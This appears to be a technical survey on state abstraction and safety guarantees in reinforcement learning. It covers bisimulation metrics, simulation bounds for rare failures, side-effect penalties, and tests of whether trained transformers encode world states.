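A penalty for collisions is less reliable than a label because other rewards can offset it. With a penalty of 10 per collision, the expected reward for driving fast is 0.9 in A and −2 in B, which separates the aisles. But if the company raises its pay for deliveries through the crowded aisle to 3.9 for a fast one and 1 for a slow one, the expected rewards become 0.9 for driving fast and 0.5 for driving slowly in both aisles, and reward-based bisimulation merges them again.

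### Why reward-based metrics collapse

Estimated probabilities almost never match exactly, so researchers who train encoders usually replace bisimulation with a *bisimulation metric*, a distance that is zero for bisimilar states. A common version considers a single policy π:

d(x, y) = |r(x) − r(y)| + γ W(x, y).

Here r(x) is the expected reward under π, and γ is a discount factor below 1. W(x, y) is the average distance between the next states of x and y when we pair them up as closely as possible. Training adjusts the encoder until the distances between latent states match d.

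*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) shows that distances under this metric are at most the largest difference in reward divided by 1 − γ. If the policy earns the same reward everywhere, all distances are zero and the encoder can map every state to one point. The paper warns that this can happen early in training when rewards are rare.

For safety, the collapse can also happen late in training, because the metric shows less about where accidents are possible as the policy gets better at avoiding them. Suppose the reward is −1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and a careful policy never fails from any state it visits. The metric then gives all those states a distance of zero from each other, even when a single wrong action would be fatal in one and harmless in another.

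Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong limit the size of the latent vectors, add a bonus reward for transitions the model predicts badly, and use an inverse dynamics loss, which trains the model to recover an action from the latent states before and after it. In a version of the Mountain Car task with distracting noise, every method without the bonus stayed close to zero reward. A method that used no bisimulation also failed, probably because it rarely found the reward, so this result is only weak evidence of collapse. They also caution that removing seemingly irrelevant information could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations.

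Recent revisions make the distances larger without making them measure danger. In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the rewards with random draws from a learned reward predictor whose variance cannot fall to zero. They prove that the expected spread of distances stays positive even where all rewards are zero. But the noise alone can produce this spread, so it would also separate equally dangerous states. The predictor does learn from rewards summed over several steps, which helps if a penalty falls within those steps.

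*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. In its example, the policy gets a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability in each of two states, but the actions that lead to each reward differ between the states. The usual metric compares the average rewards, which are equal. The paper's version averages the differences between individual rewards, which gives a gap of 1/2. By the same formula, each state also has a gap of 1/2 from itself. In the warehouse, where each action gives the same reward in both aisles, the formula cannot show which aisle is more dangerous.

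Delgrange and colleagues describe a metric that needs no rewards. Two states with different labels are at distance 1, and the distance between any other two is γ W(x, y). However, the metric covers only one policy. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that full bisimulation can be too strict, because it accounts for policies the agent may never use, while a single-policy metric can be too weak, because it becomes outdated when the policy changes. A latent safety filter changes the policy every time it overrides an action. Full bisimulation is therefore the right choice for a filter, which must account for what would follow actions that the current policy never takes.

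### Models that err towards caution

In verification, the one-sided condition on safe labels extends to transitions. A latent model *simulates* the real system if, whenever state x can move to x′, the latent state of x can move to the latent state of x′. A latent state must also be labeled "failed" if any state in its fiber has failed. Every real path to failure then appears in the model, so if the model contains no path to failure from latent state z, no state in z's fiber can fail in the real system.

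An "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm. Suppose the robot can reach state x₁, from which it cannot crash, but can never reach state x₂, from which it could crash. If the encoder merges x₁ and x₂, the model contains a path to a crash that the real robot cannot follow.

For the carts without the lamp, such a model includes both "stopped" and "fallen" as outcomes of braking. It rates both carts unsafe, which is a false alarm for the sound one. Some models, called "bounded MDPs", give their transitions ranges of probabilities. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, describes interval value iteration, an algorithm that computes bounds on values in these models. Over ten coasting steps, the range for either cart's risk would be 0 to 0.65. This is less precise than the average of 0.33 from the ordinary model with equal numbers of sound and faulty carts, but it is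 true of both carts.

A model that keeps only likely transitions has the opposite bias. If one cart in a hundred has failed brakes, the most likely result of braking is always "stopped", so the model classifies every cart as safe. Any predictor that outputs only its best guess can miss failures this way. If a model contains only transitions that every state in the fiber can make, any failure it finds is real, but finding none doesn't prove that the system is safe.

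Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, apply a one-sided rule to an agent that is still exploring. They divide the state space into boxes so that every unsafe state the agent has visited lies in an unsafe box, along with at most a limited share of safe states. From the resulting model they extract small sets of transitions that lead to failure, and the agent practises on these offline. This reduced safety violations during exploration by an average of 40.3% compared with two standard learning algorithms.

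Ji and Filieri's method treats unvisited regions as safe, so it accounts only for failures the agent has already experienced. It also merges neighbouring boxes if they have the same label and nearly the same chance of entering an unsafe box on the next step. This test may not distinguish a state that is certain to fail in two steps from one that will never fail.

### When the agent chooses the actions

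So far, "safe" has meant that nothing the agent does can lead to failure. Usually, though, it means only that the agent can avoid failure by choosing well. Under this weaker definition, extra transitions are harmless only if they are extra outcomes of existing actions. Extra actions make the model too optimistic, because they add ways to avoid failure that do not exist.

*Alternating simulation* ensures that a strategy that avoids failure in the model corresponds to one that avoids it in reality. For each action b that the model offers in latent state z, and each real state x that maps to z, it requires a real action a that matches b. Every real outcome of taking a from x must have a counterpart among the model's outcomes of b.

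A car must steer right if an obstacle is slightly to the left of its path, and left in the mirror-image state. If an encoder merges these two states, no action is safe in a model that includes every outcome. This is a false alarm, because each real state has a safe action. The designer could instead give the model the action "steer away from the obstacle", which means right in the first state and left in the second. The model's "safe" verdict is then correct, but carrying out the action requires the obstacle's position, which the latent state does not contain. The framework of Delgrange and colleagues allows this kind of translation, since the real action may depend on the real state as well as on the action chosen in the model. A controller with access only to the latent state could not use it.

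### The coarsest partition that is enough

In 1997 Dean and Givan published an algorithm that starts from any partition of the states and finds the coarsest refinement in which all states in a block have the same probabilities of moving to each block. It splits blocks whose states differ in these probabilities until none do. If the starting blocks are "failed" and "not failed", the result is the coarsest bisimulation that respects the failure label.

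In the warehouse, the starting blocks are {H} and {A, B, D}. When the robot drives fast, the chance of reaching H is 0.01 from A, 0.30 from B and 0 from D, so the second block splits into three. A third aisle with the same collision chances as B but ten times the reward would stay in B's block, because the partition doesn't depend on rewards. The designer can make the partition even coarser by treating failure as permanent, so that what happens after an accident no longer separates states.

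Exact agreement is easier to handle than approximate agreement. Abel reports that Even-Dar and Mansour proved that finding the smallest partition is NP-hard when merged states need only be similar, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

The partition's use determines how coarse it can be. Two blocks, V ≥ 0 and V < 0, are enough to label the states of a deterministic system. A filter that re-encodes the full state at every step and chooses among m actions needs at most 2^m blocks, one for each possible set of actions that keep failure avoidable.

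Neither partition is generally enough to predict future latent states. Suppose a partition by safety value merges the car's state with its mirror image, and the two are equally common in the training data. The model then predicts a crash at the next step with probability 1/2 whichever way the car steers, even though it labels the current state safe and the driver could easily avoid the crash.

Remembering a few earlier latent states does not always solve the problem. Allen and colleagues give a four-state example in which two states share a latent state. From that latent state, one action returns the agent to its starting point with probability 0.5 if we know only the latent state, but with certainty if we also know how the agent arrived. The other action can keep the agent in the shared latent state for any number of steps without removing this difference, so no fixed length of memory is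 enough. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a five-state example in which merging two states makes both the next state and the reward depend on the previous action.

To plan inside the model, a designer can again use Dean and Givan's algorithm. For a deterministic system, the best starting partition is "failure is still avoidable" and "failure is no longer avoidable". The result can be coarser than when the algorithm starts from the failure label, because it does not record how soon an unavoidable failure will happen. But this starting partition requires first computing the safety value on the full state space, which a learned model is often meant to avoid.

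### Limiting side effects needs a finer partition

Avoiding a failure set is a narrow goal. An agent can meet it and still break every vase in the room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose a penalty that doesn't require anyone to list the vases. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γ^N],

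where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. With γ = 1, this is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. The penalty, called *relative reachability*, compares the current state x with a baseline b, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its last step:

penalty(x; b) = average over all states s of max{ R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0 }.

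In one of their test environments, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Neither push can be fully undone, because after pushing the box back the agent stands on its other side. A penalty based only on whether the baseline remains reachable is therefore at its maximum for both pushes. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the push into the corner, because it makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable.

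Relative reachability depends on which individual states remain reachable, so few states can be merged without changing it. Suppose a robot can break any of 100 vases but repair none, and can otherwise move freely. With γ = 1 and all vases intact in the baseline, breaking k vases makes a share 1 − 2^−k of all states unreachable. The penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and almost 1 for ten. If the only failure is falling down the stairs and the vases do not affect the robot's movement, the coarsest safe partition merges states that differ only in their vases, but preserving relative reachability requires distinguishing all 2^100 combinations of broken and intact vases.

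More generally, an encoder can merge x and y without changing any penalty only if R(x; s) = R(y; s) for every state s. If s = x, the left side is 1 because the agent is already at x, so the right side must also be 1. But getting from y to x takes at least one step, so if γ is below 1, the right side is at most γ and the encoder cannot merge any two distinct states. If γ = 1, it can merge two states only if the agent can get from each to the other with certainty. When failure is permanent, two such states have the same lowest long-run risk, because the agent can move from one to the other without failing and then follow the safest policy from there. The partition for relative reachability is therefore at least as fine as the one for long-run risk, and the vase example shows that it can be much finer.

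*Low impact agency* (2023) describes a later variant, the future tasks approach, which is equivalent to relative reachability in deterministic environments and so limits merging there in the same way. Krakovna and colleagues also test an alternative, attainable utility, which replaces the list of all states with a chosen set of reward functions and measures how far the agent's actions change the best achievable value of each. An encoder then needs to preserve only those values, which can allow much more merging. But someone has to choose the reward functions, and the method doesn't penalise a side effect that changes none of their values.

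## How small must prediction error be before reachability can be trusted?

A trained model cannot predict perfectly. If its one-step predictions are off by at most ε in every state, its estimate of the probability of failing within H steps is off by at most Hε. For this bound to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 over 1,000 steps, ε must be 0.00001 or less. Training loss does not measure ε because it is an average, and a model with a tiny average error can still be completely wrong about a rare hazard.

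### The bound for a fixed number of steps

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes. If a cart falls with probability 0.3 and the model predicts 0.2, the distance is 0.1.

Suppose the agent takes action a in a real state x, which the encoder maps to z. Running the real system and encoding the result gives one distribution over the next latent state, and the model predicts another from z and a. Let ε be the largest distance between the two over all states and actions. Assume that the latent state shows whether failure has occurred and that the policy chooses actions based on it.

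Now run the real system and the model side by side. If two distributions are at distance ε, we can draw one sample from each in such a way that the samples differ with probability at most ε. As long as the two runs have had the same latent states, the policy picks the same action in both, so their next latent states agree with probability at least 1 − ε. They agree for all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H, and in that case either both runs fail or neither does. Therefore

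|real failure probability − predicted failure probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

This bound holds for every policy that acts on latent states, so the model's estimate of the lowest risk these policies can achieve is also off by at most Hε. If a designer picks the policy with the lowest predicted risk, its true risk can exceed the lowest achievable risk by up to 2Hε, since the model may underestimate the risk of the chosen policy and overestimate the risk of the best one.

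In reinforcement learning, the version of this result for rewards is called the "simulation lemma". Lobel and Parr (2024) prove a sharper version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* by tracking how much probability the two distributions still share after each step. Older proofs add a new error at every step, so their total can exceed 1. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, Hε is 1, which gives no information, and the sharper bound is 0.63, which is hardly better. A robot that makes ten predictions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. For Hε to guarantee that the error in its hourly risk stays below 0.001, ε must be below about 3 in 100 million.

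### A leak of one in a million

Suppose a machine fails with probability one in a million at each step, and the model predicts that it never fails. The model's one-step error is 0.000001.

| Steps | Bound Hε | True failure probability | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.99995 | 0 |
| No limit | infinite | 1 | 0 |

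Without a time limit, the model's error is as large as it can be. A smaller leak only makes the error grow more slowly, so no positive ε gives a guarantee over an unlimited horizon. Lobel and Parr use the same kind of two-state system to show that their bound is tight.

Bisimulation metrics without a discount have the same problem. Let d be the distance between a state that never reaches failure and one that moves to failure with probability δ at each step. Then d = (1 − δ)d + δ, so d is 1 for every positive δ and 0 if δ is 0. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) points out that such jumps make the metric unreliable when the probabilities are estimated from data, and proposes a stricter relation between states that rules out the jumps. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues,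 2026) proves that this relation holds for exactly those pairs of states whose distance stays small under every small enough change in the probabilities. It also gives an efficient algorithm that decides where the distance is continuous.

*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses a condition under which undiscounted values change smoothly with the transition probabilities, which is that the set of possible transitions stays the same. The leaking machine violates this condition because the model treats a possible transition as impossible. Even when the condition holds, the error must be small compared with the rare probabilities. Suppose that at each step a robot finishes its job safely with probability one in a million, fails with the same probability, and otherwise carries on. It eventually fails with probability 1/2. If the model's failure probability is one in ten million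 per step, it predicts an eventual failure probability of 1/11, although its one-step error is below one in a million.

Discounting makes the error in the leaking machine look harmless. If failure at step T counts as γ^T, a leak of δ per step has the discounted failure probability

γδ / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.000001, the score is about 0.0001, so the model's prediction of 0 looks almost perfect. Lobel and Parr mention that a discount can be read as a chance of 1 − γ per step that the process ends. With γ = 0.99 it ends after 100 steps on average, and few machines with this leak fail that early. With γ = 0.999999 the score rises to 0.5. But the worst-case error in the score is roughly ε/(1 − γ) when ε is small, so a discount that reveals slow leaks also requires a much more accurate model.

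### What it costs to merge the carts

Suppose one cart in 10,000 has failed brakes. A model trained on log loss pays −ln p for an outcome to which it gave probability p, and the unit is the *nat*. If the latent state keeps the lamp, the model knows what braking will do and pays nothing. If it merges the carts, its best forecast is a fall with probability 0.0001. It then pays

- −ln 0.9999 ≈ 0.0001 nats when a sound cart brakes, and
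- −ln 0.0001 ≈ 9.21 nats when a faulty cart brakes.

The average is 0.9999 × 0.0001 + 0.0001 × 9.21 ≈ 0.00102 nats per braking event. A ride has ten coasting steps on average and one braking step, so merging increases prediction error by about 0.00009 nats per step.

That is very hard to notice. Even a perfect model cannot predict when the ledge will appear, so its loss is 0.325 nats per coasting step, or 3.25 nats per ride. Merging the carts raises this loss by 0.03%. A test set of 1,000 rides has a 90% chance of containing no faulty cart, in which case the two models get practically the same score.

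At the ledge, though, a sound cart is certain to survive and a faulty one is certain to fall. The merged model assigns both a 0.0001 risk of falling. The model's one-step error for the faulty cart is therefore 0.9999, so the Hε bound is too loose to be useful, even though the average error over all steps is only about 0.00002.

Averages can still be useful. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a simulation lemma in which ε is an average over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. The same reasoning bounds the error in predicting failure within H steps by H times the average error along the policy's path. The merged model passes this test because its forecasts are right for the fleet as a whole, though not for any single cart.

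To bound the error in a single state, we divide the average error by the share of steps spent in that state. A faulty cart is at the ledge in about one of every 110,000 steps, so an average error of 0.00002 allows an error of about 2 there. Since no probability can be off by more than 1, this bound doesn't limit the error in that state.

### States the training policy rarely visits

Unlike faulty carts, which are rare whatever the agent does, some states are rare only because the training policy avoids them, and a new policy can make them common. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the training policy almost never takes an action that leads into a region where every reward is negative. The region hardly affects the loss, so the model can be badly wrong about it, and here it predicts a reward of 20. The best policy according to the model then takes the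 agent straight into that region.

Any algorithm that searches the model for high scores tends to find such errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition that a policy learns to exploit repeatedly. They propose training the model to minimise the largest gap, over all policies, between a policy's real value and its value in the model. If the only reward is 1 for entering the failure set, this gap is the error in the discounted failure probability. They also prove that finding the worst policy amounts to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the agent earns a reward wherever the model's one-step error is large. In their continuous control experiments, the method cut prediction error in the important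 regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. However, it needs real data from those regions, and if the hazard is physical, someone has to enter them to collect it.

The gap arises in practice with self-driving cars. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that the drivers and safety operators who record driving data resolve most conflicts before they escalate, so world models trained on the recordings predict safe endings for dangerous scenes too. The same distortion occurs when the operator lifts every cart off the track before it can fall. The paper proposes a model that learns from both ordinary and safety-critical outcomes, and tests it partly on real sensor data from staged pedestrian crossings.

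*Where World Models Break* (2026) uses a limited number of queries to search for realistic starting conditions and action sequences for which a world model's prediction is severely wrong. It then retests each failure with new random seeds and with slightly edited inputs. Across several benchmarks and families of world models, it found reproducible failures that average scores had hidden. Such a search can prove that a model is unreliable, but an unsuccessful search puts no bound on ε.

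### Guarantees for learned discrete models

Delgrange and colleagues measure a model's error where the agent will use it. Their *transition loss* L is the average total variation distance between the encoded next state of the real system and the model's prediction. The average covers the states and actions that one particular latent policy produces in the real system in the long run. Under that policy, the real and the predicted discounted probabilities of reaching a labelled set, such as the failure set, differ on average by at most

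γL / (1 − γ).

The bound requires a system that keeps restarting or returning to its usual states, and an encoder that preserves the labels. Delgrange and colleagues preserve the labels by copying them into the latent state.

They also bound the difference between two merged states x and y by the same expression multiplied by 1/ξ(x) + 1/ξ(y), where ξ is the share of time the policy spends in a state. This bound applies to individual states, but it is very weak for rare ones. For the merged carts with γ = 0.99, the average gap is at most 0.002, while the bound on the difference between a sound and a faulty cart at the ledge is about 200.

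An engineer can estimate the loss L from recorded steps, and about 33,000 steps are enough for an error of at most 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. But Delgrange and colleagues estimate an upper bound on L, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the next latent state, averaged over the steps. In a random system, this bound stays above zero even for a perfect model. For a coasting cart it is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18, which raises the guarantee for a perfect cart model to about 16 when γ = 0.99.

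On five standard simulated control tasks, most measured transition losses were between 0.2 and 0.6. When Delgrange and colleagues sampled past data uniformly during training on the pole-balancing task CartPole, the encoder ended up using only two latent states, so they sampled transitions from rarely used latent states more often.

The follow-up work, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, included the transition loss in the training objective and produced usable latent policies up to ten times faster. The guarantee has the same form. It covers only the distilled policy, a simplified copy of the original policy that acts on latent states, and is again an average over the states this policy visits in the real system. The measured losses ranged from 0.13 to 0.65 with γ = 0.99, so the bound on the error of a probability ranged from 13 to 64. The verifier's discounted failure probabilities, between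 0 and 0.07, are sound for the latent models, but a bound this large does not extend them to the real systems. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 at this discount would require a loss of about 0.001.

The theorems in *Deep SPI* cover policies other than the one that collected the data, provided they stay close to it. No action's probability may rise by a factor of 1/γ or more, which is an increase of about 1% when γ = 0.99. For every latent policy within this range, the theorems bound the gap between real and predicted return from the starting state in terms of the reward and transition losses, which are averaged over the states that the data-collecting policy visits. The bound is on discounted return, so it applies to failure only if the reward measures failure.

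A latent safety filter violates the condition as soon as it intervenes. If the task policy brakes with probability 0.01 and the filter forces it to brake, the probability of braking rises by a factor of 100.

A further theorem in *Deep SPI* says that states with nearby latent states also have similar values under the new policy, except for a share of states that shrinks as the losses shrink. A hazard that affects one cart in 10,000 can easily fall within that share. The method did separate two critical states in a small maze. The agent saw only pixels and started at random in an upper corridor or, less often, a lower one. At the end of either corridor, moving right was safe, but moving up brought a bonus in the upper one and a much larger penalty in the lower one. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, merged the two end cells and learned to always move right, with a return of about 4.8. Deep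 SPI kept them apart and reached about 8. The penalty was part of the reward here, so training favored separating them.

### Interval abstractions for systems with cameras

A designer can also give up on single probabilities and use ranges. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, do this for systems whose controller and dynamics are known and whose only uncertain part is a neural network that estimates the state from images. They divide the state space into tiles, record the network's estimates in each tile and compute a confidence interval for the probability of each estimate. A verifier then finds the lowest probability of meeting the safety requirement that these intervals allow. If this is 1 − β, the theorem states that

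Pr over training data [ Pr over trajectories (trajectory is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

The outer probability is over repeated data collection. If an engineer collected the data many times, the intervals would contain the true probabilities in at least a fraction 1 − α of the attempts. The inner probability is over new runs in the same environment, from the chosen starting state and over a finite time. Because it is an average over runs, it does not guarantee that every run is safe, or that the machine is safe in every hidden condition. If the brakes have failed, the known dynamics no longer hold and neither probability applies. The setup also draws a new image disturbance at every step, which excludes fog or a dirty lens that lasts for a whole run.

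The theorem assumes that the intervals are jointly valid at level α, but the published algorithm does not fully guarantee this. It divides α among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles, and the two case studies have 576 and 1,008 tiles. It also computes intervals only for estimates that occur in the data. A misreading with probability 0.001 has an 82% chance of not appearing in 200 samples. If the finished model then assigns it probability zero, it has the same error as the model that ignored the leak.

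In a simulation where an agent had to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.69 when the agent started in the far corner and 0.84 when it started closer. These guarantees were conservative, since the agent succeeded in every trial in all four test sets from the unchanged environment. The guarantee also depended heavily on tile size. In a separate test, halving the tiles' width raised the guaranteed probability from 0.036 to 0.9998.

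Peper and colleagues use fresh data from a new environment to compute, for each tile, how likely it is that the true probabilities still lie within the old intervals. They report the median across tiles because tiles with little data would make the minimum very low. The median was between 0.65 and 0.78 in the unchanged environment and 0 in all ten strongly shifted ones, so it detects large changes well. But it is a weak guarantee, since up to half the tiles may conform less well than the median.

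*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee about states instead of trajectories. Its method tests a learned safety policy on randomly drawn starting states and derives a cautious estimate of the safety value. With confidence 1 − β, the probability of drawing an unsafe state that the estimate classifies as safe is at most ε. This takes about (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1) samples, or roughly 1,600 for ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001. If carts arrive at random and one in 10,000 is faulty, a method with ε = 0.001 can classify every faulty cart as safe and still satisfy the guarantee. To rule that out, ε must be below 0.0001, which takes more than 158,000 samples at the same β.

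## Do trained sequence models tell apart states with different continuations?

A transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan encodes almost every intersection separately. One trained only on shortest routes does not, although both predict a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. Even the model trained on random routes outputs illegal turns on some long trips, because its signal for the current intersection weakens on those trips. A model can therefore encode a difference between states that its outputs fail to reflect.

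### The Myhill–Nerode theorem and two tests

A *finite automaton* has finitely many states, and the current state and input together determine the next state. Some inputs may be illegal in some states, just as a taxi cannot turn right where no street leads right. The automaton is *minimal* if no two of its states have exactly the same legal continuations.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, groups histories if the same continuations are legal after each of them. If there are finitely many groups, the minimal automaton has one state per group, so for any two states, some continuation is legal from only one of them. That continuation may be long, up to Moore's bound. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) extends the idea to agents with limited memory and a finite horizon, comparing probabilities of observations instead of legality.

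In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the theorem into tests for trained models. They count a model as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01.

- *Sequence compression* compares two histories that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same corner with the same destination. The model passes if it accepts the same continuations after both.
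- *Sequence distinction* compares histories that lead to different states, q₁ and q₂. The *boundary* is the set of continuations that are legal from q₁ and become illegal from q₂ only at their last step. *Boundary recall* is the share of this set that the model accepts after the first history but not after the second. *Boundary precision* is the share of the model's own boundary that really is legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂.

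A model fails at compression when it treats one state as two, and at distinction when it merges two states. Merging can hide a danger completely. Splitting a state is less serious, but the model then makes two different forecasts for the same situation, and at least one of them is wrong.

### Legal moves without a board

In "cumulative Connect-4", two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If a model always gives each column a probability of 1/7, its output contains no information about the board. But if the columns are 1,000 high, each can hold 0 to 1,000 disks, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of states. The model's next move is certain to be legal in all of these.

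This model accepts every continuation after every history, so it passes every compression test and has a boundary recall of 0 for every pair of different boards. A test needs at least 1,000 moves, all into the first column, to separate an empty board from one with a single disk in that column. Fuller boards can differ sooner. For one pair that Vafa and colleagues show, the difference can appear after four moves or take up to 30, depending on which moves are played.

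They also prove that exact next-token prediction recovers the automaton, where "exact" means that after every possible history, the model gives positive probability to all the legal tokens and no others. A continuation is legal if each of its tokens is legal after the ones before it, so a model that gets every step right gets every continuation right. The uniform model violates this condition in only 0.7% of states, but those are the states in which differences between boards show up.

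The proposition covers only outputs. As with the carts, a transformer can produce exact outputs and still leave a difference out of its latent state until an output depends on that difference.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin and a destination, then a list of compass directions. The state is the current intersection and the destination, which makes about 21 million combinations. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks.

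| Training routes | Number of routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs but did badly on both tests. The random-walk model had far more data, but the amount of data alone probably doesn't explain its advantage. The noisy routes contained 14 times as many tokens as the shortest paths, and training on them brought almost no improvement.

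The compression test samples 30 continuations after one history, and the model fails if it gives even one token in them a probability below 0.01 after the other history. The random-walk model scored 1.00 when the test compared only the next turn and 0.50 when it compared whole continuations.

Its recall of 1.00 comes from a limited test of 1,000 random pairs of states, which usually lie in different parts of the city. The test built the true boundary from continuations of at most five turns, so a difference that appears only after thirty turns would not have affected the score.

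To visualise the errors, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from 6,400 routes that the random-walk model generated. Their algorithm added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they instead used correct routes corrupted at the same error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was not just making occasional mistakes in following a correct map.

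They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of the shortest-path model's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%. For the random-walk model, 93% of routes were still valid with a 50% chance of a detour, and 51% with a 75% chance.

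Models trained on the board game Othello showed a similar contrast. One trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and 1.00. When random legal moves replaced a tenth of the models' moves, 5% of the championship model's games remained valid, compared with 97% of the synthetic model's.

In a third experiment, eight language models solved puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. No model scored above 0.53 on compression. Newer models have long since replaced all eight, so these results are mainly useful as an example of how a model can solve a task accurately without judging equivalent situations consistently.

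### What the activations contain

Testing a model's outputs can't show whether it lacks a distinction or has it but doesn't use it. To find out, researchers examine the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for each token.

Suppose a process repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, and an observer starts reading at an unknown point. After "01", the next bit is the random one. After "10", the 0 is equally likely to have been the random bit or the start of a new cycle. The next bit is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either history. But the bit after that is certain to be 0 after "01" and has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 after "10". Like the two carts while they roll, the two histories have the same next-step forecast but different futures.

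The *belief state* after a history gives the probability of each hidden state of such a process. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether next-token training produces activations that encode it. One of their processes emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. Linear regression recovered the belief states from the transformer's activations, and distances between the recovered states matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match). Differences in next-token predictions explained these distances with an R² of only 0.31.

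This matters for reachability because the risk under a fixed policy, like the probability of any test, is an average over the hidden states weighted by the belief state. If a linear readout can recover the belief state, another can recover the risk. However, the regression worked for this process only when it used all the layers together, so a monitor that reads a single layer, even the final one, could miss the distinction.

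The processes had only three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer uses the beliefs it encodes. Evidence from ordinary text is more limited. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found only one group of features in a language model for which predictive and causal tests both supported the interpretation that the features encode such beliefs, and it describes its findings as preliminary.

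*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) identifies two indirect ways that next-token training preserves information the next token doesn't require. First, later positions can use the activations at earlier positions, so errors at later positions also train those earlier activations. Second, a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature learned where it is useful also appears where it isn't. In an Othello model, these two effects led the model to encode squares that had no influence on the next legal moves. The total training pressure to encode these squares was about half as strong as for squares that did matter, and the model encoded them less accurately. The lamp is this kind of feature while the cart is still rolling.

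### A correct map and illegal turns

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the random-walk taxi model had a much better map than its routes suggested. They computed the average activation for each intersection and identified the taxi's position by finding the nearest average. This was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections. A linear readout also found the correct next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves at intersections it had not been fitted on.

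The shortest-path model did lack the map. The readout reached 90% accuracy at only 12.7% of its intersections. In 2024, a different readout recovered the current intersection in 91% of test examples for the same kind of model. The methods differ, and an average over examples can also hide poor accuracy at intersections that routes rarely cross.

To find out whether the random-walk model uses its map, Beckmann and colleagues edited its activations. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves. While the taxi was at one, they subtracted that intersection's average activation and added the other's. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the correct move for the other intersection. It did so in 8% of trials when they used random intersections, and never without the edit.

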